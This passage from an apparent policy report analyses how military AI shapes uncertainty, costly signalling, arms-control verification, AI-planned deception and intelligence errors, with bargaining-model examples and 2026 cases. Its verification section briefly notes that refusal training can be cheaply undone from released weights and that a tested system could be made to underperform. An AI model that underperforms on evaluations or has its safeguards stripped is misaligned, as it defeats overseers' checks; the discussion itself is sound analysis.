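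Sabotage of this kind is partly a commitment problem, because a state that expected to dominate could not credibly promise to leave its rivals alone. Private information affects when those rivals attack and whether they have the right target. Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders' beliefs about a rival's AI can matter as much as its actual capabilities.

### Whether faster development would shorten the danger

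Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, when states cannot tell how close their rivals are to it, and that getting through this period quickly might reduce the danger. She defines AGI as a system that can reason, learn and plan by itself across many fields. She compares the period before it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She also expects AGI to help governments predict how a rival would react.

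A shorter period of uncertainty is safer only if the yearly risk of war does not rise enough to offset it. At a 1 percent risk per year, the total risk is about 18 percent over 20 years and about 5 percent over five. But if faster development raised the yearly risk to 4 percent, five years would be as dangerous as 20. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, thinks competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, which is a reason to expect the yearly risk to rise somewhat.

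Speed also leaves less time to respond. In Gan's main example, two countries agree to pause, and the one behind trails the leader by six months. If it secretly broke the agreement at once, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it waited two years, it would need only 5.7 months, because computing power keeps growing during the pause. Given the cost of monitoring, the agreement is worth keeping only while catching up would take at least 6.9 months, so it stops being sustainable after about 19 months. Gan's numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of either country's position, but the mechanism works against Kreps's conclusion, because the time to respond becomes too short sooner when computing grows faster.

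Kreps's defence of speed assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published evaluations, the scale of computing and what developers disclose about their models. She recognises that a state could lose by opening up while its rival stayed secretive. The gap between internal and public models makes her assumption doubtful for the most advanced AI. Fast progress may widen that gap if developers build models faster than they can make them safe to release.

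Her Cold War comparison supports better observation more clearly than speed. The United States overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union had until 1961, when better information corrected the mistake. The overestimate was part of the reason the United States built missiles so quickly, and building them did not correct it. The Cuban missile crisis followed in 1962, so a more accurate count did not end the danger.

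Forecasts also differ on when the uncertain period would end. Kreps expected full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer to right, the period before AGI will be short even without further acceleration. But two states that both had AGI could still disagree about who would win a war, because neither could easily see how well the other's forces used it.

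## How a state can prove what its military AI can do

A state whose rival underestimates its military AI may want to correct the mistake before it leads to war. To do that, it needs a costly signal, meaning one that a weaker state could not or would not copy.

The province example shows how demanding this condition is. As before, A beats a weak B with probability 0.7 and a strong B with probability 0.4, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Suppose that when A knows which B it faces, the two sides split equally what they save by not fighting. A weak B then gets 0.3 of the province and a strong B gets 0.6. If A assumes that any B without proof is weak and offers 0.3, a strong B fights and expects 0.5. Proof is therefore worth only 0.1 to a strong B, but a weak B that passed for strong would gain 0.3. A display that causes both types the same loss cannot work, because a weak B would accept a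 larger loss than a strong one would. A strong B must lose less than 0.1 by making the display, and a weak B must lose more than 0.3. A test that only a good system can pass would meet this condition if a strong B lost less than 0.1 by taking it.

### Capability, resolve and restraint

States also signal resolve and restraint. Restraint here means willingness to leave a rival alone despite having the power to dominate it.

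In 1997 Fearon distinguished two ways of making a signal costly. A state bears a sunk cost at once, whatever it does later. A state ties its hands by creating a cost that it will bear only if it breaks its word, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish it for breaking. The political scientist Kai Quek later added instalment costs, which a state will bear in future whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a base abroad, and reducible costs, which a state bears at once but can partly recover. Bomb shelters, for example, cost money now but reduce losses if the state fights. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies all four to AI.

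Costly measures, such as building shelters, are better evidence of resolve than of capability. They show that a government takes war seriously, but not that its drones can find a target through jamming.

Signaling strength can also make a state's promise of restraint less believable. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, suggests that delegating decisions to AI may make a threat more credible. But the threatened state then has less reason to think that giving way will prevent an attack, because its enemy's leaders may be unable to call it off.

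### What different displays prove

A state can display its military AI in several ways, and the most convincing ones tend to give the most away.

| Display | What a rival learns | How a state could fake it | What it gives away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test or exercise | The system worked under conditions its owner chose | Easy targets, weak jamming, hidden human operators | Flight behaviour, radio signals, tactics |
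| Parade | The hardware exists | Mock-ups, or real machines with poor software | Size and shape |
| Combat use | The system worked, or failed, against a real enemy | Inflated claims of success | Wreckage, signals, and time for the enemy to adapt |
| Cyber demonstration | The state could enter or disrupt a particular network | Taking credit for an accident | The flaw it used |
| Outside evaluation | One version's performance on the evaluator's tasks | Submitting a version that differs from the one in service | The system's weaknesses, or the system itself |
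| Inspection | What a site contains on the day | Moving equipment or changing software afterwards | Other secrets at the site |

The way weapons look can mislead even specialists. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of Cold War navies. Soviet warships looked invincible because their missiles and guns were visible on deck, while American ships looked unimpressive because they stored superior missiles inside the hull. Uncrewed vehicles, like those in China's 2025 parade, are even harder to judge by appearance.

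The Altius drones' perfect score in Taiwan is stronger evidence of their ability than a parade. Taiwan could answer doubts about how hard the tests were by letting China supply the jammers. But China would then learn which of its jammers fail, and it would have to show Taiwan equipment it would rather keep secret until a war.

Combat is more convincing than a test because the enemy chooses many of the conditions. It can also expose weakness, as the reported failures of Altius drones in Ukraine did. Chinese planners who studied those failures would learn how the drones coped with Russian jamming, but China's jamming may differ.

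Cyber capabilities are especially hard to demonstrate. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) discusses alleged American efforts to disable North Korean missiles by cyber and electronic means. North Korea could repair the flaws these methods used if it learned what they were, but if it saw only a failed launch, it might blame an ordinary malfunction and learn nothing about American capabilities.

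Letting others run a system removes most doubts about staged results. DeepSeek did this by publishing R1's weights, which also gave the model away. A developer can give away less by letting only a chosen evaluator test the system. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of Kreps and colleagues, mention that the American company Anthropic announced in November 2024 that it had placed its Claude model in a top-secret government environment, where the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons could help assess its risks. Such an assessment may reassure Washington, but Beijing would have little reason to trust the result.

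### When to reveal and when to conceal

Many weapons, such as tanks, still work after the enemy learns about them, but what Green and Long call clandestine capabilities may not. A state has to reveal such a capability to deter anyone with it, but may lose the capability by doing so. In 2016 Robert Work, the American deputy defence secretary, described American policy this way: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage."

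Green and Long say that whether a state reveals a capability should depend on how unique it is and how easily the enemy could counter it. A state should hide an irreplaceable capability that the enemy could easily counter. Their example is Canopy Wing, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command. The Soviet Union could probably have countered it fairly easily. A state has less to lose by revealing a capability it could replace, especially if the enemy is slow to adapt. In 1983, for example, the United States published intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to prove that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The intercepts came from a useful but ordinary source, and changing the communications system would have been expensive for the Soviet Union.

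A state can partly avoid the choice through deception. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked while feeding it false information about how. A CIA assessment in 1988 found no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter them. Holmes likewise recommends showing what a weapon can do while hiding the technical details. The United States has taken this approach with its LRASM anti-ship missile. According to Vaynman and Volpe, it openly acknowledges the missile's AI capabilities, and the Air Force was ordering more of the missiles in 2025. China can learn from the acknowledgement that the missile uses AI, but the acknowledgement does not prove how well the AI chooses targets.

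Revealing a military capability can be more attractive in a peacetime rivalry than in a crisis. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, use a case study of Cold War submarine hunting to argue that states in a long competition may gain enough politically from revealing a capability to justify losing some military advantage. CSBA's *Selective Disclosure* adds that doing so may lead a rival to spend money on defences and countermeasures. Both arguments are plausible, but they rest on a few well-chosen cases, some of which depend on intelligence claims that are hard to check.

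The same reasoning leads to different conclusions for different AI systems. If an AI tool can find new software flaws quickly, each flaw is easier to replace, and a state might use one up to prove that it has the tool. A targeting system that a particular decoy can fool is less suitable for a demonstration, because the enemy may notice the weakness. Secrecy also has a military drawback, as Holmes points out, because forces that never practise with a secret weapon under realistic conditions may use it badly.

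### Why states may refuse even free proof

A state can sometimes prove its strength with almost no sacrifice. In September 1862, during the American Civil War, a Union commander at Munfordville, Kentucky, refused to surrender to Confederate forces whose claims he did not believe. After a Confederate general let him ride along their lines and count the guns, he saw that his position was hopeless and surrendered without another battle.

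In most models of private information, access like this would prevent war, because a strong state would always offer it and a state that did not would look weak. Lindsey's *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* shows that access can fail to prevent war when surprise matters. In the model, B can prove its strength to A at no cost and with complete credibility. B can attack in a way whose strength both sides know or in a way whose strength only B knows. A must prepare for one of the two attacks without knowing which will come.

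Suppose the known attack is a ground offensive and the other is an AI-enabled cyberattack on A's air defences. B does better with the cyberattack if it is strong and with the ground offensive if it is weak. The table gives B's chance of winning.

| B's best attack | If A has prepared for it | If A has prepared for the other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong B: cyberattack | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Weak B: ground offensive | 0.2 | 0.4 |

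If B proves what it has, A prepares correctly and the two settle according to the likely result of a war. A strong B then gets 0.4 of the province and a weak B gets 0.2. Suppose war inflicts a loss of 0.06 on each side, and B is weak with probability 0.8, strong with probability 0.1, and has two equally good attacks with probability 0.1.

In equilibrium, A prepares for the ground offensive 70 percent of the time. A strong B that keeps its secret expects to win with probability 0.68, which is worth 0.62 after costs, so it would rather fight than reveal the cyberattack and settle for 0.4. A weak B expects 0.2 whether it fights or reveals, and it fights a quarter of the time. Fighting is worth that much to a weak B only because A sometimes prepares for a cyberattack that a weak B could not carry out effectively. If B has two equally good attacks, it reveals this and settles. War follows in 30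 percent of crises, and B is weak in two thirds of those wars.

A could prevent these wars by offering B slightly more than 0.31 at the start, but B is probably weak, so A would be giving away too much. In Lindsey's model, war is most likely when surprise is moderately valuable. If surprise is worth little, B prefers to reveal and settle, and if it is worth a great deal, A makes the larger offer.

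The result undermines the dice-game argument that an enemy's readiness to fight is a sign of strength, because in this model weak states fight too. It also means that better ways of proving AI capability would not be enough to prevent war if states did not want to use them. Lindsey illustrates the model with the Allies' secret mobile harbours, which made landing in Normandy practical in 1944. If Germany had known about them, it would have defended the coast there more strongly. The harbours are evidence of how valuable surprise can be within a war, but not of how often it leads states to start one.

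### Transparency and security

An inspection could settle doubts that remain after public displays. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states seldom allow one. In their model, state B may secretly build up its arms, and state A can respond with war or a build-up of its own. They can avoid war and build-ups through a deal in which B does not arm, A makes concessions in return, and B may open itself to monitoring. The monitoring must make A likely enough to catch cheating, but it must not reveal so much that A would rather attack than keep the deal.

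Suppose B gains 0.2 by cheating on a deal if A misses it and loses 0.3 if A catches it. To deter B, A needs at least a 40 percent chance of catching it. Suppose also that the deal is worth 0.6 to A and that war without inspections is worth 0.5. Inspections good enough to deter cheating might also help A plan an attack. If they raised the value of war to 0.58, the deal would hold. If they exposed more and raised it to 0.66, A would attack. Weaker inspections would not deter B, so no deal would be possible in that case. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing of military use except whether B was cheating, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

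Iraq is a clear case of a state that could not prove it was weak. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The remaining doubts contributed to the 2003 invasion. Iraq also planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended, so complete openness about its weapons would not have removed every American reason for concern.

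Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, where limits would have required inspections. Coe and Vaynman use the same reasoning to explain why warships should be easier to limit than cyber weapons, which are not large physical objects and are harder for a rival to tell apart from civilian technology.

An AI model is harder to verify than a warship because a developer can replace it moments after an inspection. Patell and Guest note that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. An inspector who approved a model would therefore need a way to check that nobody had changed it later. The inspector would also have to rule out a second, secret model, which might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country.

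Proving a capability safely is just as difficult. Vaynman and Volpe expect that effective checks on general-purpose AI models would require states to disclose algorithms, training data and plans for using the models. An enemy could use this information to copy the system or learn how to fool it.

### The proposal for an AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look alike and are so widespread that inspectors would see valuable secrets about both. They therefore reject the idea of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors can visit a civilian nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's conventional forces, but inspectors of AI could not avoid learning about them.

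One proposal is to make military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI. Long-range rockets are a precedent. At first, the superpowers deployed them in much the same way whether they carried warheads or satellites. By the 1970s, military missiles sat in hardened underground silos, while space rockets still stood above ground. The superpowers made these choices for other reasons, but the difference was easy to observe.

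A "cartel" of leading states and companies would set standards for military AI. Systems might have to carry a verifiable digital watermark, run on distinctive hardware or produce explanations of their decisions that people could check. States outside the cartel would have to meet the same standards to obtain its military AI. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid exclusion from valuable markets.

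The proposed watermark would help a rival recognise a declared military system but would not show how well the system fights. A state could hide a system by leaving the watermark out, so the cartel would still need audits, which could expose some of the secrets that put AI in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that major advances will remain fairly visible because companies lead the field. That is doubtful when developers keep their strongest models private.

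### Proving restraint

Patell and Guest study a state that wants to convince a rival that it will not abuse a coming advantage. Their game has two players. State A is developing AI that will let it dominate state B. A is either restrained, and would gain nothing by dominating B, or aggressive, and would gain an amount V. Only A knows which, although both begin with the same estimate of the odds. The game then has three steps:

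1. A chooses a signal and how costly to make it.
2. B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which costs each side c.
3. If B has not attacked, A obtains the advantage and decides whether to use it. Domination would cost B more than c.

B cannot tell from sunk costs whether A is aggressive or restrained. An aggressive A gains more than a restrained one by avoiding the war, so it will bear any sunk cost that a restrained A would, and then dominate B anyway. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

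Tying hands can keep the peace if A would face a penalty for dominating B of at least V, the value of domination to an aggressive A. If V is 0.6, the penalty must be at least 0.6. The same condition applies to a reducible cost that A recovers by showing restraint. In this equilibrium both types of A send the signal, so B still does not know which one it faces. The signal nevertheless solves the commitment problem, because even an aggressive A would gain nothing by breaking its word.

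A promise can also fail because governments change. If B would lose 0.2 from war and 0.8 from domination, it will attack when it thinks there is more than a 25 percent chance that a restrained A will turn aggressive.

The game assumes that A will certainly gain the advantage, which makes reassurance look harder than it may be. If B put the chance of A gaining the advantage at 30 percent, and the chance that A would then dominate it at 50 percent, B's expected loss would be only 0.12. That is less than the 0.2 it would lose by fighting, so B would have no reason to go to war even without a signal.

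Imposing a large enough penalty would be difficult. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control, which could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But such powerful AI might make the United States rich enough to bear the loss, or the United States might take the chips back by force. They also warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons could alarm rivals by leading them to think such weapons are close.

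### What verification can do now

Verification has worked for some objects that are large, distinctive or confined to a few sites. Examples include the limits on warships between the world wars and the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, in which the superpowers agreed to inspections once they judged the security risk had become mild. Most other Cold War agreements covered arms that each side could monitor without the other's help.

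A state can use a supervised test to prove that its AI system has a particular ability, provided the evaluators choose the tasks and can rule out hidden human help. Proving that the state lacks an ability is much harder, because it could make the tested system underperform or keep a better one elsewhere.

Patell and Guest say the technology for verifying claims about highly capable AI is relatively new. Nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably refuse forbidden requests, so a state could not guarantee that its model would refuse them, even if its rivals had full access. Some researchers propose building controls into AI chips to limit how they can be used, but the developers of one such design say it may need several more years of work.

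Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. Such weapons do not yet exist, and their owner would have a reason to make the sensors falsely register an attack. A weapon that disabled itself outside a permitted area would be easier to build and check, because it would have to detect only its own location.

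## Whether AI-enabled intelligence reduces uncertainty about the military balance

A government that cannot get convincing proof of a rival's military power from the rival can try to gather its own intelligence. AI may help by combining data from many sensors, tracking forces as they move and forecasting what the rival will do. If both governments learned more about each other, their estimates of who would win a war should move closer. But the rival can also use AI to hide or disguise its forces, and a government may trust its own AI too much.

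### The case that AI narrows disagreement

Since the 1991 Gulf War, American officers have hoped for near-complete knowledge of the battlefield. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025), a review of Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, quotes an Air Force chief of staff who predicted in 1996 that within about 25 years the military would be able to find and target anything moving on the earth's surface. AI has revived this hope. Lin calls the goal a "God's-eye view", in which software combines satellite and drone images, intercepted signals and intelligence reports almost as they arrive. Some analysts expect this to expose even submarines and mobile missile launchers, which are safe only while they are hard to find.

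The American military already uses such a system, the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about the project, told the Carnegie Endowment that it began with software for classifying objects in drone footage. One of its leaders then pushed for a single digital map of the battlefield that included AI.

Private companies can do some of this with public data. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Chinese firm Jing'an says it located more than 100 American warships and dozens of military aircraft by cross-checking ship and flight data over a few days in early 2026. American officials and former analysts doubt that such firms can penetrate the military's stealth communications, but they still worry about the firms' rise.

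AI can also forecast what a rival will do. Fortune (2024) reports that the contractor Rhombus Power used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80 percent certainty. One correct forecast is weak evidence of the system's accuracy, because a system that gave the same warning about every tense border would also have been right about Ukraine. The forecast covered only whether Russia would attack, not who would win.

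The record of reconnaissance satellites gives some support to the view that AI-enabled intelligence will reduce uncertainty about the military balance. But an enemy that knows about a new method of finding its forces will try to defeat that method.

### Fog of war machines

Geist argues that AI may do more to help the side that is hiding than the side that is looking. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal 2019) describes "fog of war machines", automated systems that plan deception to make an enemy's information worse. Deception has often worked, as when Britain convinced Germany that the Allies would land near Calais rather than in Normandy, but armies usually planned it haphazardly, and AI could make the planning systematic.

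One method of deception uses two competing programs. The first generates fake examples, such as the radar signature of a missile launcher, and the second tries to tell them from real ones. Each improves in response to the other until the fakes are hard to detect. A state could also mix fakes into its own real signals so that an enemy never gets a clean set of examples to train a detector on. Or it could arrange decoys and real equipment in patterns that neither people nor software can interpret.

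Decoys can defeat even a good detector. Suppose B has 20 missile launchers, and A's software recognises 90 percent of them, or 18. If B adds 180 decoys and the software mistakes 30 percent of them for launchers, it will also flag 54 decoys, and only a quarter of the objects it flags will be real launchers.

More sensors would not necessarily solve the problem. To combine their reports, A has to decide which sightings belong to the same vehicle. If three sensors each report ten vehicles, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the sightings. Adding ten decoys that each sensor also reports raises the number to about 6 × 10³⁶. Good software does not try every combination, but no known method finds the best match quickly in every case. Geist concludes that militaries cannot rely on faster computers to remove the uncertainty of war. A also needs information beyond the reports themselves to decide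 which ones to distrust.

Lin accepts most of this but points out that the mathematics concerns the worst case. Ordinary battlefields may be easier, and an approximate answer may be good enough for a commander. Both replies depend on the designers understanding the problem well, and an enemy will try to create cases the designers did not expect. But to do that reliably, the enemy would need to know something about how A's software works.

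The hider, B, has an advantage in preparing. It knows its own forces and can test its decoys against a simulated attack, while A has to plan without knowing how B will respond. Lin compares this with earlier contests in which aircraft crews countered radar with jamming, low flying and chaff (metal strips that create false echoes).

In a RAND report, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) analyse hiding versus finding as one of four contests that AI could change. According to ScienceBlog's summary, *The Next War Will Be Won*, they expect AI to coordinate swarms of decoys, move troops when satellites are not overhead, generate fake radio traffic and sometimes reveal real forces to add to the confusion. They conclude that the fog of war may thicken even if sensors improve. Geist is one of the report's seven authors, so the report develops his argument more than it independently supports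 it.

Some evidence suggests that armed forces are preparing for this kind of contest. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that the Chinese military is training troops to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to feed false data to an opponent's AI, and to overload its computers with noise. The troops also practise noticing when their own machines are wrong. This training does not prove that the methods work against a capable enemy. *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn't Ready* (Singer, 2025) describes how Ukraine hid small drones in lorries and used them to destroy about a dozen valuable Russian aircraft. The attack shows that surprise is still possible in a heavily watched war, although it relied on ordinary concealment rather than on AI that plans deception.

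Deception also has drawbacks. Decoys divert money and troops from combat, and an enemy that sees through a deception may learn what it was meant to protect. Geist and Blumenthal nevertheless warn that countries could become unable to judge the military balance at all. Even an honest attempt at openness might fail, because the other side would suspect it was staged.

A model of secret nuclear programmes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) supports part of this warning. Allison and Herzog score a state's ability to hide such a programme at 20 and the world's ability to detect it at 50, then simulate how both might change. AI improves both abilities, but they expect the technologies that help with hiding to improve quickly and smoothly, because companies develop them for commercial reasons. Detection tends to improve in jumps after a crisis.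 As both change, it becomes harder to know which is ahead. If each starting score could be wrong by 5 points, detection would still be ahead by at least 20. If both later reached 60 and could be wrong by 15, either could be ahead by as much as 30. The scores are meant to explore the problem, not to predict the future, and the result depends on the assumption that detection improves more slowly.

### Where forces are, how well they fight and how long a government holds out

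The debate about hiding and finding mostly concerns where an enemy's forces are. To judge how a war would end, a government must also know how well those forces would fight and how long the enemy's government would hold out. AI that helps a government locate enemy forces may do little to help it predict either.

Suppose A's satellites count B's drones exactly, but A does not know whether the drones can find targets despite jamming. A still does not know whether B is strong or weak, so it may make an offer that leads to war.

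AI systems learn to recognise vehicles from large numbers of labelled images. There is no comparable record of how a particular army fights, especially if it has new weapons and has not been at war for decades. Software can analyse its exercises or its performance in earlier wars, but the army may have changed since then.

A government's willingness to hold out is even harder to judge. An AI system could analyse speeches, economic data or intercepted conversations, but leaders have reasons to sound more determined than they are. They also may not know how they would react to heavy losses until they suffer them. Intercepted private conversations would be more useful than public statements, as long as the leaders did not suspect anyone was listening.

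Better knowledge of locations can even make war more likely. Suppose A would attack B's 20 launchers only if it had a good chance of destroying all of them. If A has an independent 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each launcher, it has a 12 percent chance of destroying all 20. If AI raises the chance for each launcher to 99 percent, the chance of destroying all 20 rises to 82 percent, and A has much more to gain by striking first. This is why Lonergan notes that a fog of war machine might help preserve nuclear deterrence. Uncertainty about where the launchers are protects B even if the two governments agree about who would win.

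A also has a reason to keep its tracking system secret, since an enemy that knows about a capability may be able to counter it. If it did, B would bargain as though its launchers were safe. The system would then reduce A's uncertainty about B but leave B more mistaken about A.

### When one side's better intelligence helps peace

Better intelligence about how well an enemy would fight does not always reduce the risk of war either. In the example where B may be strong or weak, A makes the harsh offer when it thinks the chance of a strong B is below 0.6, and the generous offer otherwise. Suppose A gets a report on which type it faces. The table shows the risk of war for reports of different accuracy. A report that is 70 percent accurate identifies either type correctly 70 percent of the time.

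| Accuracy of A's intelligence | Risk of war if the chance of a strong B is 0.5 | Risk of war if the chance of a strong B is 0.65 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No report | 50% | 0% |
| 70% | 15% | 19.5% |
| 90% | 5% | 6.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

When the chance of a strong B is 0.5, A would gamble on the harsh offer without a report, so intelligence makes it more careful. When the chance is 0.65, A would make the generous offer without a report and keep the peace. A report that B is weak can lead A to make the harsh offer instead, which causes a war if the report is wrong. The risk is highest when the report is just accurate enough to change A's decision. At that point, slightly above 55 percent accuracy, war follows about 29 percent of the time.

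A would still want the report, because with 70 percent accuracy and a 0.65 chance that B is strong, the report raises A's expected payoff from 0.5 to about 0.53. AI that gives a cautious government somewhat better intelligence could therefore benefit that government and still cause wars.

Fey (2015) proves in *Learning to Fight* that a state that receives a limited number of noisy signals about relative strength can be more likely to end up at war than one that receives none, although enough signals eventually make peace more likely. In a doctoral dissertation, Lindsey (2016) argues that states will often fail to gather information about their opponents, so uncertainty can still lead to war even when states are able to collect intelligence.

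The suspicion of deception can be more dangerous than successful deception. In the earlier case where the chance of a strong B is 0.5, perfect intelligence lets A avoid war. Now suppose B can use AI to make weak forces look strong. If A does not suspect this, it makes the generous offer to every B, and peace holds, but A concedes more to a weak B than it needs to. If A knows that B has this ability but cannot tell when B is using it, A's intelligence becomes useless, so A goes back to the harsh offer and war again follows half the time.

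If a strong B disguises itself as weak and A believes the disguise, A makes the harsh offer and B fights. B would choose this only if surprise improved its chances in battle, because without the disguise it could have had the generous offer and avoided war.

### Trusting the output too much or too little

A commander using a picture of the battlefield combined from many sources may not see how uncertain its parts are. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, say AI already contributes indirectly to decisions about whether to go to war, through intelligence analysis, and expect it to contribute more directly. They worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer produces. They think language models make this worse because fluent answers look like the result of careful judgement. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that the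 bias may decrease as people gain experience with AI.

Leaders can also become too suspicious of their intelligence. Admiral Frank Bradley, the American special operations commander, said in August 2026 that enemies using simple AI tools were weakening military and civilian leaders' confidence in digital information, Defense One (2026) reports. A government that distrusts its intelligence has to rely more on what it already believed. If its rival does the same, new evidence will do less to bring their estimates of the military balance closer together.

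In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an AI error nearly led American forces to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed the incident for CNN in September. An intelligence report circulated in the American military had said that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) says that an analyst at Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce the report. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo and called off the operation.

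CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources. One said the intelligence report "almost started a war", but this was the source's judgement about how China would have reacted to a boarding. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not say what the ship was carrying or where it was going.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. He acknowledges that CNN did not explain how the analyst used the AI or how anyone found the mistake, so the diagnosis is plausible but uncertain. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the information came from.

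The mistake was about what China was doing, not how strong it was, so the incident is not an example of rivals disagreeing about who would win a war. It does resemble the bargaining problem in one respect. China knew what was on the ship, but a denial would have persuaded few people in Washington, because China would have denied the charge even if it were true. Human review prevented the interception, but only after the aircraft had taken off.

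### The 2026 war on Iran

The use of AI in the war that began on 28 February 2026 is better documented for targeting than for the decision to fight. American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day with the help of Maven. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla 2026) puts the average over the opening weeks at around 500 a day, which would allow just under three minutes per target. The time per target is a rough guide to the pressure on the people approving strikes, since several teams can work at once and planners can choose some targets in advance.

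On the first day a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, killing about 150 people, most of them children. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the targeting data predated the school's opening. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on the investigation, which identified two main failures: the military missed an intelligence analyst's note, and its systems did not share information with each other. The Americans therefore had the information they needed about a fixed building but did not use it. Better integration might have prevented the mistake, and Palantir has since changed Maven so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence before recommending a target.

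Arquilla blames such errors on the Air Force's preoccupation with speed and on human reviewers' tendency to defer to the machine. He also argues that strategic air power failed against Iran, as it had in earlier wars, even with AI to guide it. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, defended the campaign as exceptionally precise. Arquilla disputes this, citing strikes on nearly two dozen other schools and on ten hospitals. But even a perfectly accurate campaign could fail if the attacker misjudged how much damage the enemy's government would endure, and an air force's ability to find and hit its targets is a poor guide to that.

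None of this shows that AI led the United States or Israel to expect an easy victory. Leaders may have been overconfident for other reasons, or they may have understood the risks and attacked anyway. A disappointing result is consistent with any of these explanations. Showing that AI contributed to the decision would require forecasts from before 28 February that leaders saw and relied on when they chose to attack.

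## Statistical evidence on hidden capabilities and the start of wars

A researcher testing whether hidden strength causes wars would have to know what each government was hiding and what its rival believed, and such evidence is rare. Outsiders do not record a capability that a state hides successfully, so the standard datasets on military power contain mostly what outsiders could count. Archives sometimes help, but after nearly a century of research historians still disagree about whether German leaders in 1914 expected a quick victory in the west. The researcher would also need to know what governments believed in disputes they settled without war, and archives usually hold less about those.

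Some critics conclude that nobody can test the private-information account. Others have looked for information that was secret at the time but is known now, or for a prediction they can check without measuring beliefs.

### Secret alliances

In *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016), the political scientists Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub use secret alliances to estimate how much rivals' beliefs about their chances of winning differed. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, they take each state's strength from the Composite Index of National Capabilities, which combines figures such as population, steel production and military spending. They identify secret alliances from a dataset of alliance treaties. They then calculate each state's chance of winning twice, once from what that state knew and once from what its rival knew.

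Suppose A and B dispute a province. A has 3 units of strength, B has 2, and B has a secret ally with another 3. A does not know about the ally, so it puts its chance of winning a war at 3/5, or 0.6. B puts its chance at 5/8, or 0.625. The estimates add up to 1.225, so if war would cost the two sides a total of 0.2 of the province's value, no division of the province satisfies both. If A knew about the alliance, it would put its chance at 0.375 and the disagreement would disappear.

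Bas and Schub estimate how mutual optimism affects the chance that a militarised dispute starts between two states, controlling for relative power, distance, types of government and existing alliances. Mutual optimism raises that chance from 2.7 to 4.3 percent, an increase of about 60 percent. The effect is smaller when they use the sum of the two estimates directly as the measure of optimism. Moving the sum from 0.8 to 1.3 raises the chance of a dispute from 2.6 to 3.1 percent, or by about a fifth.

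A militarised dispute can be anything from a threat of force to a full-scale war, and most end well short of war. The study is therefore evidence that hidden allies are associated with more confrontations, but it does not establish a link to more wars.

Bas and Schub's historical illustration has the same limit, because it is a crisis that ended without war. Serbia objected when Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia and Herzegovina in 1908. According to Chicago Policy Review, Serbia did not know of a secret German commitment to Austria-Hungary, and the two governments' different expectations about Germany made the crisis worse. Serbia backed down in 1909.

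### Whether the secret ally caused the dispute

Lindsey, whose model of surprise attack showed why states may refuse to reveal their strength, objects to the study because states do not acquire secret allies at random. A government that expects a conflict, or plans to start one, has good reason to seek an ally and keep the alliance secret.

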